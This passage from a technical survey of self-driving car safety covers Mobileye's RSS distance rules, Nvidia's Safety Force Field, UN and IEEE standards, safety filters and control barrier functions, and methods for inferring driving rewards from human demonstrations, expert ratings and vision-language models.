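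The child can still be hurt. Suppose the car is passing 2 metres from the hidden spot at 9.9 km/h, and a child running at 10 km/h appears when the front of the car is half a metre short of that spot. The child reaches the side of the car about 0.7 seconds later, while the car is still rolling at about 5 km/h. Under the rule, the child is responsible. A better argument for the rule than blaming a child is that injuries at these speeds would probably be minor.

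The later version of *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relies on general limits on the speed of hidden road users. It lets the car assume that an occluded pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in". Taken literally, this assumption would allow the car to pass the van without slowing at all for a hidden child. Someone has to set the limits, and they can depend on the place, so a regulator could require more caution near a school.

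### Choosing the parameters

The Mobileye researchers want regulators to set the parameters, while the company's later guide proposes discussions among manufacturers and standards bodies, probably with regulators as facilitators. The values chosen strongly affect the required gap. If a company assumes braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the example shrinks by 22 metres with no change to the car. The car must then brake that hard whenever the gap is too short, which is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind.

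Long gaps also reduce road capacity. At 20 m/s, a gap of 63 metres is 3.1 seconds, compared with the two seconds that many drivers learn to leave. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,065 cars an hour with gaps of 63 metres and about 1,580 with gaps of 41 metres. In mixed traffic, other drivers will also move into a long gap, and the ego vehicle has to brake each time to restore it.

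The Mobileye researchers reply that, with reasonable values, normal manoeuvres stay well clear of the limits. This is plausible for a computer-driven car that responds quickly and brakes hard on a dry road. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations for self-driving cars, describes the standard distances as intentionally conservative. It accepts them for cars on the road but uses shorter, physics-limited distances to generate tests, because the standard ones would rule out too many situations that a car could survive.

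### Hills, ice and other people's brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed examination of the formula. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research and employed one of the three, so this was a friendly critique. It confirmed the formula for common situations but found a gap in it.

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. If the ego vehicle can brake much harder than the lead car, the formula can show it stopping behind the lead car even though the two would have collided before stopping. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the lead car can brake at no more than 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²) and the ego vehicle brakes at 1 g. The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The corrected version by Koopman and colleagues, which also checks the distance during braking, gives 1.4 metres.

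A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the true values. A downhill slope of 10 per cent reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s², which lengthens the gap in the earlier example from 63 to about 80 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking. The ego vehicle's brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and the car ahead may have better tyres.

Friction can even differ between two cars on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that underestimating the grip of the car ahead is also dangerous. If the software assumes the lead car can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can brake at 8, it will accept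 a gap of 38 metres where it needs 63.

Assuming the worst case everywhere would require impractically large gaps between cars. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time. With good brakes on a good road, the gap was about 40 metres. If the following car might be on ice and the car ahead might stop almost instantly, it was 727 metres. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or icy hills, and proving safety within each one using its own worst case. The car would use the region that matches its surroundings. For example, it would switch to a region that allows for ice before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather.

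The proof then holds only if the car has chosen the right region, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but they argue that the new form is easier to work with because engineers can physically test each region's worst case and use evidence such as weather reports to choose between regions.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and answers in text) labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front camera image. The software converts these labels into values for friction and visibility. Low friction reduces the braking and steering that the envelope permits, and poor visibility lengthens the following distance. In the CARLA simulator, the system completed all its trials and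 did better than both a conventional controller and an earlier one that used a vision-language model.

The model can label the road surface only as dry, wet or snow, which match the conditions in the simulated tests. A real road can also have ice that looks like water. If the model labels such a road as wet, the envelope is too permissive, even if its mathematics is correct.

### Errors in sensing

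The distances also depend on where the sensors place other road users, and the original proof assumes these positions are correct. The Mobileye researchers treat sensing separately and propose that at least two independent systems, such as cameras and radar, should be able to detect every object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test the systems with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

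This is an ingenious way to avoid driving 30 billion miles, but it works only if the systems' errors are independent. Yang and colleagues note that rain, fog and snow interfere with cameras, lidar and radar alike. If a sudden snow squall blinds both systems once in a million hours, the rate of joint failure is at least a thousand times the target, and 100,000 hours of recordings would probably not include any such squalls. RSS therefore removes much of the need for statistical testing of planning, but some of that testing is still needed for sensing.

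### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Critics soon objected that RSS protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people from injury. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called this a misunderstanding and replied in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) that a car following RSS must never cause a collision merely because it has the right of way. It may break traffic law to avoid a crash, for example by crossing a solid line, as long as it does not risk causing another.

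RSS does not let the car choose a lesser crash to avoid a worse one. Shashua argues that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the car chosen as the better one to hit. He adds that society could allow such choices and hold whoever started the chain of events responsible for all the damage.

The argument is strong when the choice is between two occupied cars, but weaker when the car must either hit a pedestrian or dent a parked car, as in the earlier example. Someone might be lying on the parked car's back seat, but most people would still want the self-driving car to swerve. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the same problem in general terms. RSS can assign responsibility in ways that seem wrong when a car helps other road users by departing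 from the required response.

A car can also cause avoidable harm without being to blame, even when it faces no dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a crossing facing a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, it is not responsible. A careful driver who saw the pedestrian looking at a phone would slow down anyway.

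To support its claim that RSS matches common sense, Mobileye applied it to 37 crash types identified by the US road safety agency. These types cover 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles, and Shashua reported that they all fitted the model. This shows that RSS can assign fault in most kinds of crash, but not how many crashes it would prevent. Mobileye itself judged whether the results agreed with common sense.

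### Can two ranked rules replace RSS?

Censi and colleagues wrote that the two-rule ranking described earlier, which puts at-fault collisions first, "fully captures the concept" of RSS. Like RSS, the ranking keeps the car from swerving into an innocent driver and makes the car avoid a crash that is not its fault if it can do so without causing another.

The ranking captures the priority that RSS gives to fault, but it leaves out how to decide who is at fault, which is what most of the RSS paper is about. It also leaves out the safety envelope, because it scores only collisions. A car that follows another at 10 metres on the highway and doesn't crash violates neither rule, so it ranks equal to a car that kept 60 metres. RSS requires the car at 10 metres to brake. A rulebook could include a third rule about safe distance, but that rule would need the RSS formula or something like it.

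### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker Nvidia has a rival model, the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, by Nistér, Lee and colleagues, starts from the same premise as Mobileye, that a car cannot guarantee its own safety because that also depends on what others do. But it can guarantee that it does not contribute to an unsafe situation, and if everyone did the same there would be no collisions.

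In this model, every road user has a set of safe manoeuvres, such as emergency braking, that each bring it to a full stop within a finite time. The software checks whether two road users could conflict while carrying out these manoeuvres. Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)* describes the safety potential as a number that measures how unsafe the situation is.

For one car following another, this is much the same as RSS, since both require the follower to leave room to stop behind the leader. The models differ more in places without clear lanes. RSS normally treats distances along and across the lane separately and needs extra definitions for a car park. NVIDIA's model does not need a defined sideways direction, which the company presents as an advantage.

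Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* complains that Nvidia's paper does not specify the safe manoeuvre, apart from one simple example that would make driving impractical. Mobileye was criticising a competitor, but an outsider can only check a guarantee of this kind if the company publishes the manoeuvre and the parameter values used on the road, not just the formula.

### What standards and regulators have adopted

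IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, adopts the idea that a safety model's assumptions should be explicit. It lists the kinds of behaviour that developers must make assumptions about, such as how hard other vehicles may brake and how long road users take to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions or require RSS. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard goes further by using RSS to define minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

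UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and dates from 2020, contains numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which it is closing in. At 10 m/s this comes to 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. As in RSS, a delay and a braking rate separate the crashes that the car must prevent from those it may be unable to. But the UN formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed after cutting in, whereas RSS allows for it to brake hard.

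The UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must monitor its performance after deployment. A company could use RSS in its safety case, but it would have to justify the parameters and show that its brakes and sensors perform as those parameters assume.

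The regulation was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and under the treaty procedure it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

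## Safety filters: checking each action before it is taken

A safety envelope constrains a learned policy only if some part of the software enforces it. A safety filter, also called a shield, does this while the car is driving by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing unsafe ones before they reach the vehicle. Waymo's onboard backstop layer has the same role. A filter tries to prevent every collision, whereas a limit on average cost still allows some.

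*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter by two properties. It always outputs a safe action, whatever the policy proposes, and it leaves a proposal unchanged if it is already safe. A safe action must also leave the car able to avoid a crash afterwards. A car doing 100 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall, so a perfect filter would have intervened earlier.

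Real filters use a simplified model of the car and the traffic. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) require this model to include at least every movement that can happen. The filter may then reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

### Masking unsafe actions

Masking rules out unsafe actions before the policy chooses one. Suppose a lorry is alongside on the left, and the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to changing lanes to the left, 0.3 to staying in its lane, 0.1 to moving right and 0.1 to braking. The mask sets the probability of moving left to zero and rescales the others to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The policy then picks from those three.

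The software has to test every option in advance. That is easy with four options, but steering and acceleration can take infinitely many values. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a form of masking for such cases, but in their intersection study, Li and colleagues still consider masking largely limited to separate choices.

Other filters check an action after the policy has chosen it. If the action fails, the filter can replace it with a prepared response, such as braking, or with the closest action that passes, which is called projection.

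### Reachable sets and a stored way out

A vehicle's reachable set contains every place it could be at a given time. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on after one second, and between 6 and 26 metres after two. The sets soon cover most of the road. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the common remedy of removing the regions that other vehicles could reach only by breaking traffic rules and planning around the rest.

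Matthias Althoff, a co-author of the Krasowski survey, has done much of the work on applying reachable sets to cars. The main idea is that the car must always have a way out. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains the procedure, which repeats at each planning step:

1. The car already has a verified fallback manoeuvre in memory, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
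2. The planner proposes a new trajectory that leads to a new fallback.
3. The software checks the proposal against the places that others could reach.
4. If the proposal passes, the car starts to follow it and stores the new fallback. If it fails, the planner tries others, and if none passes, the car carries out the fallback from the previous step.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour produces a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and the safety check tests the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case predictions. The planned trajectory can therefore cross space that another car might enter, as long as the ego vehicle could still stop before reaching that space.

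The fallback affects ordinary driving even if the car never uses it. From 50 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s², the value in the 2018 paper, takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. A gentler stop at 2 m/s² doubles both. The software must then predict traffic twice as far ahead, so the reachable sets grow, more plans fail, and the car can become too cautious.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h$, measures the distance to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, limit how fast $h$ may fall. In its simplest form, the condition is

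$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ is the decay rate. Far from the edge, the car may approach it quickly. At the edge, it may not go any further. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\,(a - a_{\text{policy}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$$

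This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose the rule is to keep a two-second gap, so $h = d - 2v$, where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead and $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s, and the decay rate is 0.5 per second.

1. The barrier value is $h = 50 - 2 \times 20 = 10$ metres.
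2. The gap is shrinking by 5 metres a second, and acceleration $a$ increases the required gap by $2a$ metres a second, so $\dot{h} = -5 - 2a$.
3. The condition is $-5 - 2a \ge -0.5 \times 10$, which gives $a \le 0$.

If the policy requests +1 m/s², the filter cuts the request to 0. A request for −1 m/s² passes unchanged.

If the policy keeps commanding more speed, the limit tightens smoothly. Braking builds up to about 0.9 m/s² after two seconds and then eases off, and the ego vehicle settles at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind the other car. The decay rate determines how early the filter intervenes. At 2 per second, the filter would allow the first command and later brake about twice as hard.

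Engineers can also change the barrier. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses one in which the required gap grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does.

### What the guarantee covers

As in the RSS proof, the basic argument is induction from a safe starting state. Here, every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action, provided the argument's assumptions hold.

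Safety filters differ widely in what they assume about other road users. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks manoeuvres chosen by a language model, guarantees no collisions as long as other road users behave consistently with its traffic rules and motion models. The guarantee may not cover a driver who runs a red light. Krasowski and colleagues call this weaker standard "legal safety", because it does not cover collisions that others make inevitable. The barrier filter in the intersection study assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity over its short prediction horizon. This assumption fails when another driver brakes or turns, even legally.

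The filter also needs accurate sensing. In the example, if the sensors report a gap of 50 metres but the true gap is 45, the filter lets the ego vehicle hold its speed when it should already be braking at 1.25 m/s². If the sensors miss the car ahead completely, the filter applies no limit.

Finally, the brakes must deliver the braking the filter commands, and the filter must run often enough. If it ran only once a second in the example, $h$ would fall from 10 to 5 metres in the first second, although the condition should keep it above 6. Li and colleagues run their filter ten times a second and use a small neural network to estimate the remaining error.

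### When no action passes

Suppose the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops instantly. The upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration drops from 0 to −7.5 m/s². If the road is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s², no available action meets the barrier condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still avoid a collision, because it would stop the ego vehicle within 33 of the 50 metres. The software must therefore include a separate rule for this case.

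Shu and colleagues add a slack variable to their highway planner, which lets it violate the barrier condition with a penalty. In the example, such a planner would brake at the full 6 m/s² and let $h$ fall 3 metres per second faster than permitted. Their car completed 100, 98 and 84 per cent of one-minute runs in light, medium and dense traffic. Two older planners without slack completed at most 32 per cent even in light traffic, and some failures occurred because they braked too late or had no solution. Those planners also chose their manoeuvres differently, so slack may not explain much of the difference.

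In a closer comparison that changed only the slack, reducing it lowered success from 97.5 to 90 per cent on a four-lane road, and from 80 to 77.5 per cent in the hardest test. But slack turns a hard limit back into a weighted penalty, and an engineer has to choose the weight.

*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) adapts the barrier condition when the available braking changes, and applies the method to cruise control. A filter with a stored fallback already has a verified manoeuvre, so it doesn't need to find one in an emergency. But if another driver has broken the assumptions under which the manoeuvre was verified, the manoeuvre may no longer be safe, and the car can only try to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

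### Filtering during training or only afterwards

The simplest approach is to train a policy without a filter and add one to the finished car. The policy is then trained without ever having its actions changed. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which such a policy kept outputting the same unsafe action and the filter kept overriding it, so the machine swung back and forth.

Engineers can instead put the filter in the simulator. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a study of small drones, points out that the policy then learns on the same system it will later control. Filtering can also prevent crashes during training, which matters if training happens on a real machine.

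Researchers had worried that this would limit how well the policy could perform. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not limit it. With enough training, and with the same filter in place afterwards, the policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and outputs only safe actions.

The tests used a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each action followed by a fallback that brought the car to a safe state, such as a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those from unfiltered training. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. The tests had no traffic,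 and stopping was always safe, which is not true in the middle lane of a highway.

A perfect filter is also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, calculating the largest safe set exactly does not scale beyond six continuous variables. Describing the position, speed and heading of two cars takes eight, because each position has two coordinates. Road filters therefore have to approximate the set, and the theorem does not cover approximate filters.

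### Collisions and interventions in driving tests

In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) added a barrier filter to a diffusion planner, which starts with a random trajectory and refines it in steps. The filter changes the car's speed but not its steering. They tested it in nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic around recorded drives, on 68 scenes where the original planner always crashed.

Filtering the trajectory at every refinement step reduced the collision rate to 10.3 per cent. Filtering only the finished trajectory gave a rate of 16.9 per cent, perhaps because the planner could not adapt to the correction. With other safety methods, the planner still crashed in 74 to 89 per cent of scenes. One of these methods, which could change the steering, avoided a collision by swerving into the oncoming lane.

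The filter could only improve results on the 68 scenes, since the original planner had failed in all of them. The full test sets are better evidence that the filter did not ruin ordinary driving. The overall score, which includes progress and comfort, rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on one set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one. But repeated filtering made planning five times slower, reducing it to two plans a second.

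Ku and Lyu also prove that a permitted speed always exists, since a stationary car does not move closer to anything. The proof covers only the ego vehicle's motion, so another car could still drive into it. They attribute the remaining crashes to simulated cars sometimes crowding the ego vehicle from all sides.

A filter helps less when the planner already drives well. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) added a barrier check to a strong nuPlan planner, and the average score fell from 0.9437 to 0.9403, mainly because the car made less progress. In one scene the car left a pedestrian 1.12 metres of room instead of 0.73, but the tests showed no clear improvement in safety overall.

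A filter can sometimes reduce collisions without intervening more often. *ConDR* (2026) tested learned reachability filters on simulated aircraft and a drone. The filters intervened only when the estimated safety value was zero or below. The paper's own method had the lowest collision rates, and its intervention rate was at most half a percentage point above that of the other filters, except on the drone, where it intervened on 1.4 per cent of steps and an earlier method on 0.6 per cent. Better estimates of the danger probably let a filter act at the right moments instead of more often.

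### A policy that depends on its filter

A policy trained with a filter may never learn to drive safely without it. In the car-following example, the filter outputs 0 whether the policy requests 0, +1 or +3 m/s², so all three requests earn the same reward and training gives the policy no reason to prefer 0. If the filter later fails, or an engineer loosens its settings, the car may accelerate towards the vehicle ahead. Oh and colleagues always deploy the policy with the filter it trained with, so their results do not establish how it would drive without it.

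The danger is smaller if an intervention reduces the policy's reward. A filter that brakes hard delays the car, so the policy can get more reward by not triggering it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, describes policies that learn to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary overrides.

Engineers can also subtract points whenever the filter steps in, so that requesting 0 scores higher than requesting +1. Krasowski and colleagues found that this penalty improved training on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone. They measured the improvement with the filter on, so it is only indirect evidence that the policy would be safer without the filter. The penalty is also another weight that engineers must choose, and if it is too large, the policy will avoid good manoeuvres that come close to the filter's limits.

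A direct test would be to switch the filter off in simulation and count the collisions. A large increase would mean the filter had become the car's main protection rather than a backup.

### A filter that leaves the car stuck

Li and colleagues also measured how much a cautious filter can reduce performance in their intersection study. They tried two mathematical versions of a barrier filter, first with fixed strictness and then with strictness that adapted to the policy's uncertainty.

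| Filter | Violations | Frozen | Completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s |
| Fixed, Taylor version | 4.6% | 86.2% | 9.2% | 3.8 m/s |
| Fixed, exponential version | 8.7% | 82.4% | 8.9% | 3.9 m/s |
| Adaptive, Taylor version | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s |
| Adaptive, exponential version | 5.8% | 2.9% | 91.7% | 7.1 m/s |

The fixed filters had fewer violations mostly because the car hardly moved. With the exponential version, about half of the trips in which the car did not freeze ended in a violation. Part of the problem arose in training, because a car that barely moved gathered too little experience to learn to cross. The theorem about perfect filters does not apply to these filters, because they rejected too many safe actions.

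The adaptive filter loosens the barrier condition when the policy's uncertainty seems low and tightens it when uncertainty is high. This almost eliminated the freezing and still roughly halved the violations. In the harder left-turn test, violations fell from 15.5 per cent without a filter to between 8 and 9 per cent, and the car froze on 4 to 6 per cent of trips.

However, the loosening weakens the guarantee, because a policy with high estimated confidence may now go slightly past the edge of the safe set. The software estimates confidence from five neural networks, partly by how much they disagree, so the estimate can be too high when all five are wrong in the same way.

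Another remedy is to make the filter more selective. Ku and Lyu apply theirs only to vehicles whose predicted paths come close to the ego vehicle's. When they applied it to every vehicle, the driving score in the 68 difficult scenes fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the collision rate rose slightly, from 10.3 to 11.8 per cent.

The filter and the planner can also exchange information. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a separate safety layer guards against faults in the learned driving system. When the layer could use that system's lane information, it identified some obstacles as outside the car's lane and often released the throttle instead of braking hard. In a second test, the layer passed its constraints to a nuPlan planner, which sometimes changed lanes before emergency braking became necessary. The car completed 29 of 39 routes in that test, but in CARLA, where the planner replanned too late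 or not at all, every run ended early.

The same kind of exchange could free a car that is stuck behind the double-parked van because its filter keeps rejecting the same plan. The planner has to receive the reason for the rejection and generate a different plan.

### Why the reward stays wrong

The theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees the best safe policy as measured by the written reward. If that reward is faulty, the policy will do the wrong task very well, within the filter's limits. *FAITH* (2026) explicitly separates safety from the task reward by enforcing safety through the filter and including no safety term in the reward.

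A safety filter may be enough to make up for some faults in a reward. Under the CARLA reward, a car earned more by driving halfway and then crashing than by staying parked. A working collision filter rules out the crash, so the tiny collision penalty matters much less.

A collision filter does not catch other faults. Like a collision limit, it would have allowed the behaviour of the cars that never merged and the cars that sat through green lights. An engineer could add a rule against blocking traffic, but the reward would still favour any kind of waiting the rule didn't cover.

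A faulty reward also makes the filter's own errors more dangerous. If the reward gives a large weight to speed and none to spare room, the policy will tend to drive at the edge of the permitted set, because leaving more room would slow the car's progress. In the car-following example, it would stay exactly two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, even in heavy rain. If a sensor then overestimates the gap by 5 metres, the real gap is 5 metres below the minimum. A policy with a better reward would usually have left some spare room.

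## Learning the objective from human driving and human judgement

A filter leaves the policy's reward unchanged, so engineers still need a better reward. Instead of writing it by hand, they can try to infer it from recordings of how people drive, from people's ratings of driving examples, or from the ratings of an AI model trained on human text and images.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. An inferred reward can rank actions even in situations that no recorded driver met, whereas imitation only copies actions.

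Suppose a driver reaches the double-parked van, waits five seconds for the oncoming car, and then passes. The van would have left after ten minutes. Assume the driver loses one point per second of delay, $p$ points for forcing the oncoming car to brake, and $k$ points for crossing the solid line.

| Choice | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pass at once | $-p - k$ |
| Wait five seconds, then pass | $-5 - k$ |
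| Wait ten minutes for the van to leave | $-600$ |

The driver's choice is best whenever $p$ is above 5 and $k$ is below 595. So $p$ could be 6 or 6 million, and the driver may care a great deal about the line or not at all. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because all three choices then tie.

Recordings of more drivers narrow the range. A common model, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also use, assumes that people usually choose better trajectories but sometimes make mistakes:

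$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the measured features of trajectory $\xi$, such as delay, and $w$ holds their weights. If the penalty $p$ is 6, waiting is 2.7 times as likely as passing at once, so a hundred drivers who all waited would suggest a higher value. If $p$ is 20, about one driver in 3 million would pass at once, so it would take millions of recordings to distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 20 million. Collision penalties are hard to infer for the same reason.

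### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inferring the true reward from the one an engineer wrote. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. None of the test areas contains lava, so the engineer never thinks to penalise it. A robot that follows the written reward literally may later drive through lava.

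Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the test areas. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there, and calculates the probability of each possible true reward $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

$\tilde{w}$ is the written reward, $\tilde{M}$ is the test environment, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces there. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done.

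Two possible true rewards might differ only in their penalty for lava. Because the test areas contain no lava, the written reward is equally strong evidence for both. The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding places where the plausible rewards disagree. In a small grid world, it went round the lava. In another test, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to those squares, but the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

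The idea suits driving because the engineers in the Knox survey adjusted their rewards until the simulated car drove well. Their final weights are good evidence of what worked on the simulated roads, but weak evidence of what they would want elsewhere.

However, the method assumes that the engineer chooses a reward whose behaviour is approximately optimal under a true reward that the engineer knows implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. If the car already behaves badly in training and nobody notices, the method will treat the bad behaviour as intended. An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer might have written. City streets are also full of things that were absent from the simulator, so a car that avoided all of them might hardly move.

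### Human ratings and Waymo's benchmark

People can also judge trajectories that nobody has driven. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a data set of paired trajectories with a choice between them, from which an algorithm infers a reward. The usual model of such choices is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If 73 per cent of raters prefer passing the van slowly to passing it fast, the slow pass scores one point higher, and if 95 per cent prefer it, the difference is about three points. The paper still classes the inferred reward as a proxy for what the designer wants.

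*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo benchmark for end-to-end driving that is built from rare events and uses expert ratings. In a check on 6.4 million miles of logs, software picked out 0.1 per cent as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that. The benchmark's 4,021 recorded segments include scenes such as a flock of birds on the road. At selected moments, experts rate three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three must score above 6. A planner's score depends on how closely its trajectory matches those the experts rated highly.

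The PDM score would work poorly in these scenes. It needs the positions and future movements of other road users, which are hard to supply for a flock of birds. Its drivable-area gate would also fail a car that has to swerve partly off the road in an emergency.

Ratings avoid these problems because an expert can consider the whole scene without a formula. But a rating of 4 doesn't show whether the car was too close, too fast or too timid. A planner may also find a good trajectory that resembles none of the three rated ones and score lower than it should. The public ratings are useful for testing a planner, but they cover only 479 segments, which is very little data for learning a reward that has to work on every street.

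### Rewards from language and vision-language models

An AI model can judge far more driving than human experts can, and it can also write the reward. Revolve is a search method in which a language model writes reward functions as code, guided by human feedback. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Revolve in the CARLA simulator. Both completed 40 per cent of the test routes and averaged 0.6 collisions per route, the same as ChatScene, a hand-written reward.

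DriveVLM-RL itself uses models as judges during training. It calculates the reward in four steps:

1. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, compares a view from above with two sentences: "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road." The score is half the first similarity minus half the second.
2. A fast detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal in the front camera image. If it finds any, a larger vision-language model examines several recent frames and describes the danger, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. CLIP then scores the image in the same way, with this description as the bad outcome.
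3. The software adds the scores and converts the sum to a number from 0 to 1, which sets the desired speed as a share of the maximum. With the example settings, a sum of 0.05 gives 0.5, so the car should drive at half its maximum speed.
4. A formula multiplies four factors: how close the car is to that speed, how well it is centred, how well it is aligned with the road, and how steadily it drives. A collision brings a separate large penalty.

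The models assess the danger, but engineers still wrote the rest of the reward. The finished car drives without the models, which avoids the delay of running them on the road. The detector can also miss the moments when judgement matters most. For example, a double-parked van with nobody visible would not trigger the larger model, although a careful driver would already be thinking about who might be behind it.

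The researchers trained each method three times in one simulated town. The table compares DriveVLM-RL with the ChatScene reward and VLM-RL, the same group's earlier system, which uses only fixed sentences.

| Measure | ChatScene | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed, training town | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Collisions per route, training town | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Impact speed, training town | 6.05 km/h | 10.09 km/h | 1.75 km/h |
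| Routes completed, no traffic | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Routes completed, dense traffic | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Routes completed, four new towns | 14.3% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Impact speed, four new towns | 10.84 km/h | 11.04 km/h | 4.93 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL completed the most routes in the town where it trained. It had twice as many collisions there as VLM-RL, but at lower speeds. The difference in speed is uncertain, because the reported spread implies that two of DriveVLM-RL's three training runs had impact speeds close to zero and the third averaged about 5 km/h. An agent trained with another hand-written reward completed 50 per cent of the routes, which is within the noise of 57 per cent, but its impacts averaged 16 km/h.

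In the new towns, the average impact speed was 10.84 km/h for ChatScene and 4.93 km/h for DriveVLM-RL, but the car trained with the hand-written reward completed more than twice as many routes. The models' judgements seem to have made the car slow down near danger but not drive better in unfamiliar places.

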